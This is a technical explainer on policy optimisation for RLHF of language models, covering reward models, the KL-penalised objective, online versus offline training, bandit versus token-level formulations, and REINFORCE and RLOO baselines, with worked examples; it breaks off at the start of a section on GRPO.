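# Policy optimisation for RLHF of language models: online, offline and one-step bandit formulations

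## What does policy optimisation do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it responds to a prompt by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes a model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering questions helpfully. Nobody has a formula for a helpful response, and writing good examples by hand is slow, but most people can pick the better of two responses. RLHF turns these choices into a numerical score and then adjusts the model so that its responses score higher.

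Policy optimisation is that last adjustment. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a three-stage pipeline to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still introduces RLHF through the same three stages.

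The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the policy optimisation stage, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called PPO changed the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The prompts in this last stage had no human labels, and the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgements.

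The contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Policy optimisation accounts for only part of this improvement, because supervised fine-tuning alone raised the ratings and PPO then raised them further.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Labellers never supply such numbers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for them in early experiments and found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores. So the score has to come out of the choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

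$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training picks the reward model under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner of each comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, that means minimising

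$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Statisticians will recognise a logistic regression. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time, so a single ranking yielded up to 36 pairs. They kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset.

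The formula uses only differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, stress that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

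The reward model is also only a rough fit to human preferences, and everything the policy learns in the last stage depends on it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

### The objective

If the last stage simply maximised expected reward, the resulting policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring response (or on the few that tie for the top), as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows. The language model would then give the same text every time, even with a perfect reward model and unlimited sampling. An imperfect reward model makes this worse, since the top-scoring response may be one that the reward model scores too highly.

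The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In practice one also averages over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence. Ziegler and colleagues argued that the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. In their tasks of continuing a story in a given style, the penalty also helped define the task, because they asked labellers to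 judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Both terms are averages over the policy, so they fit under one sum, and writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big(r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

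The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does $\pi^*$, whatever the reward.

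### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
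|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At $\beta = 1$ the most likely response is B, although C has the higher reward, because the reference model gives C such a low probability. Halving $\beta$ raises the reward by another half point and more than triples the divergence. The last row shows the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. At $\beta = 1$ the collapsed policy scores 2.00 − 2.30 = −0.30 on the objective, below the 0.50 that the reference model scores without any training.

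### Why nobody simply computes the optimum

$Z$ is easy to compute with three responses, but infeasible to compute for a real language model because it includes a term for every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their style tasks asked for continuations of 24 tokens, so each prompt had more than $10^{112}$ possible responses.

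In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated how much reward the optimal policy would earn at a given divergence from the reference model. They drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$. Their trained policies fell well short of the estimated optimum after two million training samples and came close with longer training. The estimate was feasible only for small divergences. At larger ones, the optimal policy puts most of its probability on responses that the reference model hardly ever writes, and a sample of practical size contains too few of them.

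There are two ways to avoid computing $Z$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) rearranges the formula so that $Z$ cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, which is the basis of the offline method DPO. The older way is to move the policy towards the optimum in small steps.

### The policy gradient

Gradient ascent on the objective $J$ requires its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest. But the reward model scores finished text, which the language model generates by sampling one token at a time. This sampling is not differentiable, so one cannot differentiate the score with respect to $\theta$ directly.

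The log-derivative trick gets around this. Let $R(y)$ be the quantity to maximise. The expected value is a sum in which only the probabilities depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y).$$

This is still a sum over every possible response. But the chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

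$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big).$$

The sum is now an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. The algorithm draws responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. A response's log-probability is easy to compute because it is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Lambert presents the field's algorithms as variations on this expression that differ mainly in what they substitute for $R$ and how they limit the size of each step.

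The KL penalty fits into the same form with $R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. This $R$ depends on $\theta$, which adds a term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ to the gradient. That term is zero because it equals $-\beta$ times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always one.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy consists of three adjustable numbers, one per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The exact gradient for each number is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. At the start the mean is 0.5, so the gradients are −0.30 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.15 for C. The gradients for B and C are equal because C beats the mean by three times as much as B does, but the policy produces it a third as often. An actual training run has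 to estimate these gradients from samples. With four draws per prompt, about two batches in three contain no C, and those batches provide no direct evidence that C is good.

### Three distinctions that people run together

The gradient above is an average over responses from the policy in training. The literature uses inconsistent terms for whether a method has such responses and who has judged them. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition for language models, and that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline. The terms cover three separate distinctions.

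Online methods train on responses that the current policy, or a recent version of it, generates during training, while offline methods use a fixed set collected beforehand. The KL penalty is a reason to sample online. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that the penalty is an average over the policy's responses, so measuring it requires samples from that policy.

The distinction between *on-policy* and *off-policy* is stricter than the one between online and offline. An update is on-policy if its responses came from exactly the policy that it changes. Much online training is therefore off-policy. Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch of responses, and after the first step the policy was no longer the one that had generated them. Asynchronous systems, which generate text and update the model at the same time to avoid idle machines, increase the difference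 between the two policies. *DORA* (2026) describes batches that mix responses from several versions of the policy, with a cap on how many versions old a response may be. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), whose subtitle includes the term "online off-policy", uses one group of machines to generate responses and another to train. Sending new weights to the first group every one to four steps kept training stable for methods that assume on-policy data.

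Ziegler and colleagues used "online" and "offline" in an older sense, to distinguish *fresh from old human labels*. In their online runs, labellers kept judging the latest policy's responses and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model. Their offline runs used only labels on the original model's responses. The policy trained on its own samples in both cases, so both were online in the sense used here.

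| Set-up | Responses | Updates | New human labels during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Online | On-policy for the first step on a batch, then off-policy | No |
| The same, run asynchronously | Online | Off-policy by up to a few versions | No |
| DPO on stored comparisons | Offline | Off-policy | No |
| PPO with continual relabelling | Online | As in the first row | Yes |

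Some methods fall between online and offline. For example, iterative versions of DPO collect a new batch of responses after each round of training, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls only "partially online".

Fresh labels helped Ziegler and colleagues on summarisation but made no difference on their two style tasks. Judges preferred the summaries of the model trained with fresh labels in 64% of cases on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). Fresh labels also did not stop labellers from taking shortcuts. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the judges preferred the copies to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time, probably because copying is easy to check. The team concluded that labelling in batches, with the reward model frozen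 between them, was the better compromise. Ouyang and colleagues likewise note that one can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

### Learned rewards and checkable ones

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy optimised strongly enough for its score moves towards responses that the reward model overrates.

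The algorithms do not depend on where the reward comes from. Developers now use the same ones with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. Much of the recent evidence about policy optimisation comes from such training, and there are good reasons to be cautious about applying it to human preferences.

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. A check on a final answer applies the same rule however far the policy has moved, although a weak set of tests can still pass bad code. This weakens the case for a KL penalty when rewards come from such checks, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off. Their success without it is weak evidence about what would happen with a learned reward. Collapse onto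 a few similar responses also matters less when a problem has one right answer than when a user wants a poem. A pass-or-fail check often gives every sampled response the same mark, so the policy can't learn from comparing them, while a reward model gives nearly every response a different but noisy score. A technique that handles one of these problems well may do little for the other.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a clear advantage for online methods in learning from preferences. Its offline methods use a fixed dataset in place of the model's own samples, and the reward is learned. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method equals or beats GRPO, a popular online algorithm, on competition mathematics and code. That result is about how old the samples may be when training with a checkable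 reward. The two findings don't contradict each other, because "off-policy" does not mean "offline" and the rewards are of different kinds.

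## Is a response one action or a sequence of actions?

The policy gradient above assigns one number, $R(y)$, to a whole response. But a language model generates that response token by token, so each token could equally be counted as an action. Papers on RLHF use both descriptions, sometimes within a single paragraph. In the simplest case, the choice does not affect training. It matters when an algorithm predicts rewards from unfinished responses, rewards individual tokens, discounts later rewards or reuses old samples.

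### The two formulations

The token-level formulation is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) set it out for text generation in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The transition is deterministic and appends the token to the text. An episode ends when the policy emits an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Any step can carry a reward $r_t$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

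A contextual bandit has only one step. The learner sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect which context comes next. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) describes RLHF in these terms, with prompts as the contexts and whole responses as the actions.

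| | Token-level formulation | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy sees | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt |
| Action | One token | Whole response |
| After the action | The token joins the text and the policy draws another | The episode ends |
| Reward | Possible at every token | One per response |

Both columns describe the same language model, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

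$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Any distribution over responses of limited length factors in this way, so both formulations allow the same policies.

Treating all the tokens of a response as one action is harmless because the transitions are deterministic, so nothing new arrives from outside between tokens. A card player, by contrast, sees new cards between moves and can adapt to them, so a plan fixed at the start would be worse than playing move by move. Merging the steps is no longer harmless when a user replies or a tool returns a result partway through, because the policy's next choice can then depend on something it didn't generate.

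### From machine translation to InstructGPT

The bandit view of text generation is older than RLHF for large language models. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) considers a system that shows a user one translation and receives one score for it. The system does not receive a correct translation or scores for other translations. In structured prediction, the output has many interdependent parts, such as the words of a sentence, so the number of possible actions is enormous.

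They simulated the user with BLEU, which automatically measures a translation's overlap with a human translation, here hidden from the learner. The task was to adapt a system trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary by re-ranking its candidate translations. Learning from single scores raised BLEU from 0.258 to 0.271. A system trained directly on news translations reached 0.285, so learning from single scores closed a little under half the gap.

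*Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) made the connection to reinforcement learning explicit by describing its problem as a Markov decision process with one state and a context. In one of the three training objectives it compared, the learner samples two outputs and receives only a judgement of which is better. This objective converged fastest on both translation and a grammatical labelling task, and its gradients were the least noisy.

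*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the method to neural networks. Its algorithm applies the policy gradient estimator from the previous section to one sampled translation at a time. Training with simulated scores improved a French-to-English model, first trained on parliamentary text, by 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

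*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) frames translation as a bandit problem but solves it token by token. A second network, the critic, predicts the final rating from each partial translation, and the algorithm subtracts that prediction from the actual rating when updating the probability of the next token.

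OpenAI's work on language models also mixes the two formulations. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) rewarded only complete summaries, but their PPO algorithm counted each token as a time step, with a discount factor of 1. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues write that "the environment is a bandit environment": it presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. They then add a KL penalty at each token and a value function (another name for a critic) that starts as a copy of the reward model. A one-step problem has no partial responses for a critic to evaluate, so InstructGPT's optimiser works at the token level even though its environment is a bandit.

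Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the optimiser should match the environment, and credit Kreutzer's and Nguyen's teams with the bandit formulation. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, goes further and sees "no marked algorithmic difference" between interactively learning to translate and applying RLHF to a language model.

### When the two gradients are identical

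*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Eric Jang, 19 May 2026) shows that, in the most common case, treating a response as one action gives the same gradient estimate as treating each token as a separate action. In the note, Jang withdraws his earlier suggestion, made on a podcast, that treating tokens as separate actions makes training noisier, with variance that grows as the square of the response's length.

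The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Write $S_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the direction in parameter space that makes token $t$ more likely. The bandit estimator, with the whole response as one action, is

$$\hat g_{\text{response}} = R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t.$$

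The token-level estimator weights each token by its return $G_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards from that token onwards:

$$\hat g_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, S_t, \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k.$$

Now suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, so that $r_T = R(y)$ and every other $r_k$ is zero. Then $G_t = R(y)$ for every token, and the two expressions are equal.

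The one-action and token-by-token formulations give the same gradient for every sampled response, not just on average, so programs written for each would make the same updates from the same samples. This remains true after subtracting a baseline, as long as all the tokens of a response share it. It also holds whether the reward is a reward model's score or the result of checking a mathematical answer.

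### Rewards and predictions for single tokens

If some rewards arrive before the response ends, the estimators differ. The bandit estimator multiplies every $S_t$ by the total reward, including rewards collected before token $t$. Token $t$ cannot affect those earlier rewards, so they give no information about whether it was a good choice. They add noise to the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. Once the text before token $t$ is fixed, so are the earlier rewards, and $S_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens because their probabilities always sum to one.

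A two-token response shows the size of the effect. Each token is independently good or bad with probability one half, with a reward of 1 for a good token and 0 for a bad one. For a parameter that sets the log-odds of a good second token, $S_2$ is $+0.5$ when that token is good and $-0.5$ when it is bad. The table gives the estimated gradient in each of the four equally likely cases, for four ways of weighting $S_2$.

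| Weight on the second token | Good, good | Bad, good | Good, bad | Bad, bad | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Total reward minus its average | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Reward from the second token on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total reward minus an exact critic's prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

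All four rows have the right mean. When the total reward is the weight, a good first token followed by a bad second one gives −0.50, which makes the bad token more likely. Dropping the first token's reward cuts the variance by a factor of five. Subtracting the average total reduces it equally here, but is less effective for longer responses. For the last of 100 such tokens, the variance would be about 6.2 with the average total subtracted (second row), but still 0.0625 with the earlier tokens' rewards dropped (third row).

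Dropping past rewards usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but not always. If the first token always earned a reward of −1 and the second always earned +1, the total would always be zero and the gradient estimate would have no noise. Counting only the second reward for the second token would then add some, unless a baseline removed it.

The calculation in the last row of the table requires no token-level rewards. An accurate critic predicts a total of 1.5 after a good first token and 0.5 after a bad one. Subtracting this prediction from the final total isolates what the second token contributed. A critic can therefore assign credit to individual tokens from a single final reward, if its predictions are good. In PPO, as Lambert describes it, the critic is an additional copy of the model, trained on the policy's own samples to predict the return at each token. Experiments, including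 those of Ahmadian and colleagues, must determine whether these predictions are useful enough in RLHF to justify training a critic.

Standard RLHF has token-level rewards of one kind even when the reward model scores only whole responses. The KL penalty contains the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is a sum over tokens. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) spells out the usual arrangement: the reward model's score goes to the last token, and every token carries its own share of the penalty. Without discounting, the return from token $t$ is then

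$$G_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

At every token, the bandit estimator uses the penalty for the whole response, while the token-level estimator leaves out the penalty from earlier tokens. So Jang's identity is not quite exact for RLHF with the usual penalty, though it is exact for training on verifiable rewards without the penalty.

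Richer token-level rewards would make the token-level estimator more attractive, but they are hard to obtain. Jang notes that whether a response is helpful, gives a valid solution or passes tests often depends on the whole response, and that attempts to score single tokens often reward the wrong thing.

### Old samples

The formulations also differ when an update uses responses from an earlier version of the policy. Importance ratios correct for the mismatch, and the exact ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. PPO instead applies and clips each token's ratio separately.

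If every token of a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, well inside a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. Clipping by response would therefore remove the incentive to make a good response still more likely, while clipping by token would keep it. On the first update after sampling, all the ratios are 1, so the choice makes no difference, and it makes little difference as long as the policy changes little.

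### Discounting and the IMDB experiment

With a single final reward and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the token-level estimator gives token $t$ the weight $\gamma^{T-t} R(y)$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the weight on the first of 100 tokens is $0.95^{99}$, or 0.6%, of the weight on the last. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 37%.

Discounting makes sense in a game that awards points throughout, because a move probably has more to do with the next few points than with distant ones. This reasoning does not apply to a response that receives one score at the end, since its first word may be "yes" or "no" and determine whether everything after it is right. Shortening the horizon, the number of steps to which a reward can be credited, does not help either. With a horizon of one token, a summariser like that of Stiennon and colleagues would learn only from its last token and otherwise keep behaving like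 the model it started from. A short horizon would make sense if labellers marked individual words as good or bad, since each mark would then belong to a known token.

Ramamurthy's team nevertheless found a benefit from discounting. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone for 48 tokens. The reward came from a classifier trained on reviews with sentiment labels, so the experiment used a learned reward but no human comparisons. They ran PPO and their own variant, NLPO, which blocks unlikely tokens during sampling. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text higher probability. They averaged the results over five runs.

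| Discount factor | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO sentiment | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.4 | 0.489 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

Without discounting, sentiment was about the same but the text was much less fluent. Ramamurthy and colleagues equate a discount factor of 1 with the bandit setting, and conclude that a discounted token-level formulation is "at least sometimes more effective for language generation".

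However, the experiment compares discount factors within a token-level algorithm, and every run used a critic. The settings listed for the IMDB task include a parameter, set to 0.95, that blends actual rewards with the critic's predictions. At that value, even without discounting, the first of 48 tokens receives only 9% of the final reward directly, and the rest of its signal comes through the critic. The runs that represent the bandit view therefore relied on predictions from partial responses, which a bandit method doesn't use.

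Discounting also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty for early tokens, because it shrinks the final reward but leaves each token's own penalty at full size. This may be part of why the discounted runs stayed fluent. The result is a reason to be careful with $\gamma = 1$ in similar set-ups, but only weak evidence against treating a response as one action. Ziegler and colleagues had already used a discount factor of 1, and Lambert gives 1.0 as a common choice for RLHF.

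### Why long responses are noisy

Jang's erratum keeps one part of the original claim, that noise can grow with the square of the length, but attaches it to the length itself and not to either formulation. Take a single parameter, so that each $S_t$ is a number. The variance of the bandit estimator expands into

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R \sum_{t} S_t\Big) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{Var}(R S_t) + 2 \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(R S_i, R S_j).$$

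The variance of a sum of $T$ per-token terms depends on $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances. A response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 covariances. If they were all positive and of a fixed size, the total variance would grow with $T^2$. When the only reward is at the end, the token-level estimator is the same as the response-level one, so it would be equally noisy.

When samples are on-policy and each response gets a single reward of limited size, the variance stays below the upper bound found by counting terms. For two different tokens, the product $S_i S_j$ averages to zero because the later factor averages to zero whatever text precedes it. The average of $(\sum_t S_t)^2$ is therefore the sum of the averages of $S_t^2$, which grows in proportion to $T$ if those averages stay bounded. Multiplying $\sum_t S_t$ by a reward between −1 and 1 cannot increase its average square, so with a pass-or-fail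 reward the variance grows at most linearly with length.

The variance can grow quadratically with length when the reward itself varies more in longer responses, as a sum of token-level rewards can. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to which token the policy chose. If each $S_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the bandit estimator has variance $T^2\sigma^2$. The token-level estimator drops past rewards and has variance $\tfrac{1}{2}T(T+1)\sigma^2$, about half as much but still quadratic. Averaging over $n$ responses divides the variance by $n$, so keeping the variance the same when the length doubles takes twice as many responses under linear growth and four times as many under quadratic growth.

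### What a single action leaves out

Treating the response as one action removes the need for a critic that predicts, from a partial response, how good the finished response will be. This avoids the critic's prediction errors and saves a model that may be as large as the policy, as it was in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon's team. Ouyang's team had a related difficulty. They found that training reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made these models less suitable as starting points for a value function, and used models with 6 billion instead.

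The bandit view also removes planning over later turns, since the episode ends with the response. For example, a clarifying question may be the best way to begin a conversation and still score below an immediate answer. One-step training will favour the question only if the reward model's score already includes the question's benefit to later turns.

The algorithm computes one advantage for the whole response and applies it to every token, so credit assignment within the response remains unsolved. If a response explains a theorem correctly but gets its date wrong, and the error pulls the score below the baseline, the update lowers the probability of both the correct explanation and the wrong date. Training can separate the two only through other samples in which the same explanation appears with the right date and scores well. Nguyen and colleagues describe this problem in translation, where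 the model receives a score for its output but "knows neither where its mistakes are" nor what a correct version looks like.

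## How do REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO learn from whole responses?

When a response counts as one action, the policy gradient multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by a single number. Using the raw reward gives the right gradient on average but a noisy estimate from a few samples. If every reward is positive, for instance, each update pushes up the log-probability of every sampled response, including bad ones. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO therefore use an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the policy's average reward. They differ in how they compute the baseline and whether they rescale the advantage.

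### REINFORCE and the baseline

Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the update, though Lambert suspects it is a backronym. The nonnegative factor is the learning rate $\alpha$, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. One update of a language model goes as follows.

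1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy.
2. Compute each response's reward $R(x,y)$, which in RLHF is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response.
3. Subtract the baseline $b$.
4. Change the parameters by the average over the batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \mathrm{mean}\Big(\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big).$$

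Subtracting $b$ does not bias the gradient, because its expected contribution is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big) = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof moves $b$ outside the average, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on earlier batches, or on other responses drawn independently. In the extreme case, using a response's own reward as its baseline would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

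A baseline can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose two responses are equally likely, with rewards 11 and 10, and one parameter sets the log-odds of the better one. Without a baseline, the estimated gradient is 5.5 or −5, depending on which response the policy samples. The mean of these estimates is the true gradient, 0.25, but their variance is about 27.6. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples give exactly 0.25.

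Ahmadian and colleagues describe a cheap choice of baseline, the average of all rewards so far in training:

$$b = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x_s, y_s).$$

This moving average needs only one response per prompt, but it is the same for every prompt. On an easy prompt, where even weak responses score above the average, the update makes nearly all of them more likely. Learned rewards make this worse because the level of their scores is arbitrary for each prompt, and a shared baseline leaves those differences in the advantage as noise.

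### RLOO: the other responses as the baseline

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, samples $k$ responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other $k-1$:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\big(R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)\big).$$

The algorithm then averages $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the responses and takes a gradient step. The policy draws its responses independently, so each response's baseline is independent of that response, and the proof above applies. If the reward model adds the same constant to every score for a prompt, the constant cancels in $A_i$.

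RLOO needs $k$ generations per prompt, but each response contributes to the gradient and to the baselines for the others. RAFT, which Ahmadian and colleagues tested against RLOO, also samples several responses but trains only on the best one. In their tests with learned rewards, RLOO had higher win rates than PPO and DPO.

### GRPO: the group's mean and standard deviation

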